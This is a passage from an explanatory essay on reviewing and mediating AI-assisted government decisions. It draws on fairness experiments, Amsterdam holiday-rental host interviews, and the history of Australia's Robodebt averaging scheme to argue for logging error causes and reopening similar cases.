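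People may want a review to correct errors or because they think they are owed one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a design that can help separate these motives. Participants repeatedly choose between two hiring processes. The processes randomly differ in who decides, how many qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, and whether applicants get an explanation, a human from the start, a human re-review after rejection or an independent bias audit. Because the features vary independently, the value of a re-review can be calculated as a simple difference:

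effect of re-review = share choosing processes with it − share choosing processes without it

If people want the re-review only to correct errors, this difference should shrink as wrongful rejections become rarer. If it stays the same, they probably value the re-review for other reasons too. An authority could use the same design for benefit decisions and add mediation as another feature. It would have to take into account that benefit claimants cannot choose another authority the way job seekers can apply to another employer.

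### Human involvement and the belief that it improves decisions

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 people to rate the fairness of decision procedures in predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People strongly preferred procedures that combined a computer with extensive human involvement. They had little preference between procedures where a human did all the work and those where a computer did most of it. They seemed to prefer human control because they thought it made decisions more accurate.

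In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in a survey experiment with 223 participants about a system the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. In one version, software evaluated a reported address and its result triggered a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant considered the software's output and decided whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied the model type and data source, but neither had a clear effect of its own.

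Participants rated a civil servant working with software higher than software alone on ability (η² = 0.32), benevolence (η² = 0.18) and integrity (η² = 0.24). The presence of a human therefore explained about a third of the variation in perceived ability. The integrity result was exploratory because the researchers had not planned that test in advance. Higher ratings for ability and integrity went with higher ratings for fairness. Benevolence ratings were negative in both versions, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

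In the loan experiment, human oversight made no difference, but the bank employee stepped in only when the software was uncertain, while the civil servant made every final decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the civil servant's more active role may explain the different results. They also asked different questions, starting with the decision-maker's qualities instead of the fairness of the procedure.

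Both experiments concern the first decision, so they provide little direct evidence about review or mediation. They do suggest that people care whether a reviewer visibly has the power to decide, and a reviewer-mediator who can only invite the authority to change its decision may seem less effective. Participants who agreed with the rental policy also rated the decision-maker's integrity slightly higher, so an authority's survey about its reviewers may partly measure what people think of the benefit rules.

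The belief that a human makes decisions more accurate may be wrong. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, human oversight did not prevent discrimination. In the online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred algorithmic recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they delegated a decision completely. Keeping a human in the loop increased this share by 7 percentage points but reduced accuracy.

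Those participants were choosing how to delegate a decision, not appealing against one. A reviewer who has the cleaner's payslips can add information that the software lacked, so human review could well improve accuracy. But the authority has to check whether it does, because people may like human involvement even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

### What holiday-rental hosts asked for

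In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Unlike rating scales, interviews let people say they wanted a procedure the researchers hadn't offered. Each host received a fictional letter with their own name and address. It gave them a first warning for illegal renting, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and invited them to object by phone within six weeks.

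The hosts then saw an information sheet about the system, which listed the features that had raised their risk score, with numbers such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported them was anonymous. All of the hosts wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but these numbers did not tell them what they had done wrong. "Don't give me these numbers," one of them said. A host with a valid licence could send it in, but someone who had never rented out the property would find it much harder to prove it. In this situation, some hosts began to question the system itself.

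The hosts generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, show empathy and deal with unclear cases. Many wanted one willing to look for a solution with them. This is fairly close to the attitude of a reviewer-mediator, though a good reviewer with full power to decide could have it too.

Many also asked for a third party to mediate, because the authority knew more and had more power than they did. The researchers had told the hosts that the objection would stay within the organisation, so the request was partly a reaction to an internal review. One host wanted someone "equally informed but who did not build the system". This person would have legal and technical knowledge, know about similar cases and ask questions on the host's behalf.

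That role combines a mediator, an independent expert and an adviser, so one neutral person could not fill it. If an authority appointed a friendly facilitator without technical knowledge and called this mediation, the hosts would still lack much of what they had asked for.

The hosts also agreed that correcting the software's mistakes should not be their responsibility. A few wanted compensation for the time they would spend on an objection. One proposed that the municipality contact people before sending a warning and discuss why the system flagged them. So some hosts may like best an early conversation that makes both review and mediation unnecessary.

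### When a pleasant procedure leaves a wrong decision in place

If Tyler is right that people accept decisions more readily when they feel fairly treated, good treatment can spare someone whose debt is correct a pointless court case. It can also lead someone whose debt is wrong to stop contesting it, like the cleaner who withdrew the objection after a patient explanation.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 people with wrong decisions go through a curt review, which corrects 30 of them. Of the other 70 people, 40% go to a tribunal, and the tribunal corrects 80% of their decisions:

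30 + 70 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 52 corrected

Another 100 people go through a pleasant mediation, which corrects 40 decisions. The remaining 60 people feel that someone has listened to them, so only 15% continue to the tribunal:

40 + 60 × 0.15 × 0.80 ≈ 47 corrected

The mediation finds more errors than the curt review, but fewer people end up with a correct decision. It would have to correct about 46 decisions itself to match the curt review's total. People surveyed after the first stage would probably still prefer mediation, because those who stopped too early do not know it.

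The size of the real effect is unknown. The loan experiment offers some indirect support. Yurrita and colleagues report that participants were generally willing to endorse a refusal if it came with explanations and a way to contest it, even though they could not know whether Kim's refusal was correct. In real mediations in Albuquerque, minority parties got worse results than others but were the most satisfied.

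A rude reviewer would drive some people to the tribunal and make others give up, so unpleasant treatment is not a safeguard either. Yurrita and colleagues discuss a better aim, that people should consider a procedure fair when it actually is. They warn that explanations could also manipulate people by making a system seem fairer than it is.

Once independent reviewers have re-examined a random sample of closed cases, the authority can compare fairness ratings from people who received correct decisions with ratings from people who received wrong ones. If both groups give equally high ratings, those ratings are not evidence that the procedure finds errors.

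*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes conditions that do not depend on how people feel. The provider of a system should not be able to choose which appeals the reviewers may hear, reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, and the route from a decision to a remedy must be visible. Without these conditions, it argues, the public learns from appeals that "process" is a performance. But people may take a long time to learn this. The cleaner has only one dispute and cannot see whether the reviewer could open the payslips, so someone else has to check.

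### Why people in need may react differently

In most of these experiments, researchers asked people to imagine a decision. This let the researchers change one feature at a time without denying anyone a benefit. Yurrita and colleagues cite research in which reactions in laboratory-like studies approximated real-life reactions well. They made their own scenario more realistic by interviewing hosts and adapting the letters to each one.

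But people tend to consider a procedure fairer when it gives them what they want, and this is one of the strongest influences on a real claimant. The loan experiment used a story about someone else, Kim, to reduce this bias. That makes it easier to isolate the effect of an appeal, but the result may not predict how people feel when they are refused money they need for their own rent.

The participants didn't experience the delay either. Half of them finished the loan study in under eight minutes, for which they earned about $1.50. A British claimant may wait weeks for a reconsideration and then months for a tribunal. In a scenario, a long conversation with a sympathetic reviewer takes up none of the participant's time. A person borrowing money to buy food may prefer a quick decision, or accept a poor settlement that they would have rejected in a survey.

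A conversation could also matter more to people in greater need. A form may be enough to contest the decision on Kim's holiday loan, but someone accused of hiding income may badly want to explain themselves to a person. The loan experiment found no sign that the effect of the right to contest depended on whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. But both loans were imaginary, so the result does not show that people in financial trouble would react the same way.

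The hosts also differed from many benefit claimants in that they all had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to digital platforms. A few said they would not have taken the time to read the information sheet outside the interview, but some noticed problems with the system only because they read it. A claimant with poor eyesight, little time or no adviser might never notice such problems.

Research on people who have contested a decision avoids some of these problems. In the survey of social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, 230 people who had appealed were also asked about the difficulties they encountered, though having a post removed rarely affects whether someone can pay the rent. For benefit decisions, researchers could ask claimants to rate the procedure before they learn the result and again afterwards. Comparing the ratings would show how much of their satisfaction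 came from how they were treated and how much from the money.

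## Whether one correction helps other people

After the cleaner's debt is reduced to €600, the program that divided the yearly income by twelve is still running. It will treat the next person with irregular pay the same way. If an official had made the mistake instead, a different official might have handled the next case correctly.

The number of people affected depends on the kind of error, so the authority has to know why a decision was wrong before it can tell who else needs help. Even a good review may not find the cause, because a reviewer can correct a debt using only the person's payslips.

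### What a ruling or an agreement leaves behind

A precedent is a ruling that later decision-makers must follow or at least consider. If a court rules that the statute forbids averaging, the authority has to stop averaging for everyone. A tribunal's ruling usually decides only the case in front of it, but by publishing its reasons the tribunal can still warn the authority and give other people an argument to use in their own cases.

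A private agreement usually doesn't help other people. A cleaner who settles a disputed debt for half gets a document with the amount and a payment plan, but a neighbour with the same problem will never see it. The authority could learn from the agreement, but it may not try. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four Australian agencies use the results of tribunal cases and found that none put much emphasis on analysing the cases they settled.

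Up to 81% of second reviews of Centrelink decisions end in a settlement, and the investigators could not establish why. Applicants may have found better evidence or understood the decision once someone explained it, or the agency may have agreed to recover only part of a debt. Better evidence would be a reason to change what the agency asks for at the start, and a misunderstanding would be a reason to rewrite the letter, but an agency that records only "settled" cannot tell which change it needs to make.

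### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the cleaner's problem a national one. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to recover suspected overpayments of benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system averaged yearly income as in the cleaner's case, but over fortnights instead of months. Suppose a casual worker stayed on an employer's books all year but earned the whole A$26,000 in the six months before claiming a benefit:

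averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The worker truthfully reported no income while on the benefit, but the system assumed A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

Justin Greggery, a barrister who assisted the later public inquiry, describes the next steps in *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023). The department asked people to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the tax figure, the system raised a debt from the average. People who honestly agreed could therefore be given a wrong debt, since the yearly total was often correct. The cleaner would have agreed with it too. The department then deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors or took tax refunds. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were about five years old.

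Averaging was unlawful because entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Officials had previously calculated overpayments from actual fortnightly income, which took much more work. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the existing legislation did not permit averaging. An expert who reported to the inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website, that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

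In *Automated Decision-Making and Review of Administrative Decisions*, Allars (2024) attributes the damage to the unlawful policy that people encoded in the system, not to automation itself. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had followed its instructions would have found no error.

### Hundreds of rulings that did not stop the scheme

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which has since closed, often won. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that debts from automated averaging were unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's count of similar cases. In 431 of them, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had averaged the income. In another 114, it accepted the averaging:

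431 ÷ (431 + 114) ≈ 79%

So independent human reviewers were fairly good at finding the error. But the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), which means there was one favourable ruling for roughly every 880 people.

The rulings had little effect on other cases because the tribunal's first level held hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to the second level, where the decision would have become public. The department instead accepted each of Carney's rulings without appealing, rejected the reasoning and went on averaging. An authority can therefore avoid a precedent without any mediation by not appealing the cases it loses.

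The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although the staff had other work. Nobody had to read every decision, because if someone had recorded in a few words why each debt failed, "averaged income" would have appeared hundreds of times.

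Precedent can also spread errors. The inquiry found that the 114 decisions that accepted averaging were made without considering the relevant statutory provisions. If one of them had become binding guidance before Carney's first ruling, later reviews could have repeated the error.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office looks for patterns, did not stop the scheme either. It opened an investigation in early 2017 and concluded that April that the scheme complied with legislation and policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. An outside body that depends on the authority's account can endorse a faulty system.

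In 2018, after leaving the tribunal, Carney published an article about averaging. The article and another tribunal decision prompted the Department of Social Services to get outside legal advice, which his private rulings had not done. The draft advice found averaging impermissible, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. By then the error had already been found, and the department needed someone who could stop the averaging.

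### How Robodebt ended

In early 2019 a university student, Ms Masterton, asked the Federal Court to declare her debt unlawful. The department recalculated the debt because it had counted some of her income twice, and then reduced the remaining A$700 or so to zero. Clearing her debt put at risk a ruling that could have helped other people, because the parties then argued about whether there was still any point in one. Greggery explains that the court could still consider the question through a second applicant, Ms Amato, because the facts of her case did not allow the department to recalculate her debt to zero.

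The government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, confirmed in September 2019 that the averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded Amato's case shortly before the hearing. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on averages, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero all debts that relied on averaging, according to a summary by the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government also promised to repay what it had collected.

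The scheme therefore ended with a concession rather than a judgment after a full hearing. Unlike the reduction of Masterton's debt, this concession was public and concerned the method. A mediated agreement could in principle have the same effect if the authority published the fault and corrected everyone's debt. But getting an authority to sign such an agreement would be much harder without a court date approaching.

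A class action, in which one case represents many people, led to a first settlement of A$112 million. The court observed in 2021 that much hardship could have been avoided if the government had followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed them. The first settlement did not take account of information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). A group settlement helps more people than settling one case, but the group can accept too little money if it does not know what the authority knew.

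The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could compel evidence, and it heard more than 100 witnesses and obtained over 900,000 documents. It came too late to stop the debts, but it explained why the ordinary safeguards had failed. Its 57 recommendations called for a clear path to review, a body to audit automated systems, and access to those systems' rules for independent experts. They also called for the new tribunal to publish first-level benefit decisions with wider implications.

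Parliament has since adopted some of this. The Administrative Review Tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers significant for the law or government policy, and it can report systemic problems to ministers. A special panel can issue guidance decisions, which tribunal members other than judges must take into account. These rules would probably have made Carney's first ruling public. In March 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a general law on automated government decisions.

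An authority does not have to accept every tribunal ruling as correct. In August 2024 a ruling cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated another group of debts, and the department announced that it would keep to its own interpretation. In a later case, the High Court unanimously accepted the department's reading of the disputed wording, according to the department's *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026). The wait was still hard on the people affected, but the disagreement was public and a court resolved it. A duty to either follow a tribunal's reasoning or appeal against it would make this the normal way to handle such disagreements.

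### When an agency should avoid settling

The US Administrative Dispute Resolution Act encourages federal agencies to use mediation and similar procedures, but also lists six conditions under which an agency must consider not using them (U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, section 572(b)). The right-hand column applies these conditions to AI-assisted decisions, which the Act does not mention.

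| Condition | Example with an AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|
| The matter needs an authoritative ruling as a precedent | Thousands of debts depend on whether the statute allows averaging |
| It raises significant policy questions that need further procedures | One claimant disputes whether the authority should use fraud scores at all |
| Consistent results are especially important | Two people with the same monthly pay would owe different amounts because one bargained better |
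| It significantly affects people outside the talks | A new rule for matching addresses would change other households' benefits |
| A full public record is important | Other claimants need to know a model's error rate to challenge their own scores |
| The agency must be able to change the outcome later | New tests might show that the model behind an agreed refusal was biased |

If someone else's wages appear under the cleaner's tax number, probably none of these conditions applies, and a quick agreement is fine. If averaging is official policy, at least the need for precedent and consistency and the effect on outsiders count against a private deal. The cause may be unknown when the objection arrives, so a reviewer-mediator should look for it before discussing terms, and refer the rule to someone else if it seems to be at fault.

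Referring the rule should not delay the cleaner's correction. The authority can reduce the debt to €600 now and ask a court or tribunal about averaging in a separate test case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that an agency could pay for the other side's lawyer in such a case, so that the tribunal hears both arguments properly.

The American list is useful as a checklist but gives weak protection. The agency only has to consider the conditions, and under section 581(b) of the *Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996* courts cannot review its choice. So the agency, which would lose most from a precedent, decides whether one is necessary. The list also covers only procedures led by a neutral third person, so it would not have applied when the Australian department reduced Masterton's debt to zero on its own.

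### What mediators can report

A supporter of mediation could reply that a public institution's mediator sees many similar disputes and can publicly describe what they have in common, as the French employment agency's national mediator did in his annual report. Mediators can also question a rule that a reviewer has to apply, as in the case of the French factory worker's average wage.

This is an advantage when the rule is lawful but unfair. A tribunal might have had to confirm the low benefit. But an exception for one worker does not help the next one unless someone changes the regulation, and a mediator can only propose that change.

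An office without binding powers can expose an error affecting many people, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did in August 2023. Six years after clearing Robodebt, it found that before December 2020 Services Australia had unlawfully spread earnings across two or more benefit periods. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Ombudsman reported that both responsible agencies accepted this. The practice, called income apportionment, differed from Robodebt's averaging over a year, but it also assigned money to periods by formula.

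Confidentiality limits what a mediator can report, with some exceptions. Under the US Act, a mediator generally may not disclose what the parties said or wrote for the talks. A court can order disclosure to help establish a violation of law, but only if the need outweighs the harm to confidence in future mediations. Researchers may collect information from the talks as long as nobody can identify the parties or the specific issues. The research exception is of little use for warning others about a particular rule, because the warning has to identify the issue.

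However, the final written agreement is not confidential under these provisions, and evidence available outside the mediation does not become confidential because someone mentioned it there. The mediator could report that the authority's calculation contained twelve identical monthly amounts while keeping the cleaner's remark about the second employer private. The mediator's rules should expressly allow such reports, and the authority should not be able to use the agreement to block them.

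### Reopening similar cases without a request

Reviewers and reviewer-mediators could use the same procedure after a correction. They would first log which figure was wrong, what evidence corrected it, and which rule, data source or model version produced it. The log must allow "cause unknown" as an entry, which should trigger a further check. The agreement that halved the cleaner's debt would get this entry, because nobody had found out why €2,400 was wrong. For the same reason, the log should include disputes that ended without change.

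The authority would then search for similar cases. For the averaging error, it could look for every debt calculated from monthly incomes that all equal one twelfth of the yearly total. Some of those people did earn the same amount each month, so each match would need checking. Errors from a biased model are harder to trace because no single step in the calculation shows which cases are wrong. The authority would have to re-examine a random sample from the affected group and then decide whether to review the whole group.

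Next, the authority would pause collection and reopen the cases it had found, without waiting for anyone to object. Reviewers should first use records the authority already has or can get from employers. If they have to contact the person, they should not treat a lack of reply as confirming the debt, because Robodebt raised debts that way.

An invented example shows how much this could add. Suppose averaging made 6,000 debts too high, and ordinary reviews and mediations corrected 400 of them. A search finds 90% of the other 5,600. How many of those the authority can correct depends on whether pay records still exist:

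no search: 400 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 7% corrected

records for half of the cases found: (400 + 5,600 × 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 49%

records for a tenth of them: (400 + 5,600 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 15%

Missing records are a serious problem. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* reports that when officials checked a sample of old files for income apportionment, most records with employment income were affected, but officials could recalculate only a small proportion. Most of the recalculated debts fell, and a few people were owed money.

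The authority therefore needs a rule for debts it can no longer calculate. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) compared several options, including waiving all potentially affected debts, recalculating them all, and making the old method valid retrospectively. One option would validate the old method retrospectively and pay people who applied. It would restart work on about 160,000 paused debts (Office of Impact Analysis, 2025).

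A payment scheme that opened in January 2026 offers up to A$600 for each eligible debt, but the debt remains and payment is not automatic, according to a Department of Social Services fact sheet (2026). Because payment is not automatic, the scheme has the same obstacles as review on request. Under the rules on the Federal Register of Legislation, the department's head can start an internal review of a decision under the scheme without an application. A similar power over the debts themselves would be more useful.

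Cancelling every affected debt helps people who would never apply, but it also forgives some money that people did owe. A narrower rule would cancel only the part of a debt that rests on the faulty method. The cleaner would still owe whatever the authority could prove from actual monthly pay. This would cost the authority more when its records are poor, which seems fair because it made the claim.

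Reopening cases together could also reduce tribunals' workload by sparing them from hearing the same argument hundreds of times. Boughey (2026) notes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies.

Finally, the authority would publish totals for each cause: corrections logged, similar cases found and reopened, decisions changed, money returned, and cases it could not recalculate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends quarterly internal reports on tribunal outcomes, including settlements, for senior executives and staff. Such reports alone might not have stopped Robodebt, because senior officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme started. With public totals, an adviser helping one person with an averaged debt could have seen that the tribunal had already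 rejected hundreds of others. An outside auditor with access to the log and the case files would still have to check the totals, because an authority that wants to keep a profitable rule can record every correction as a one-off mistake.
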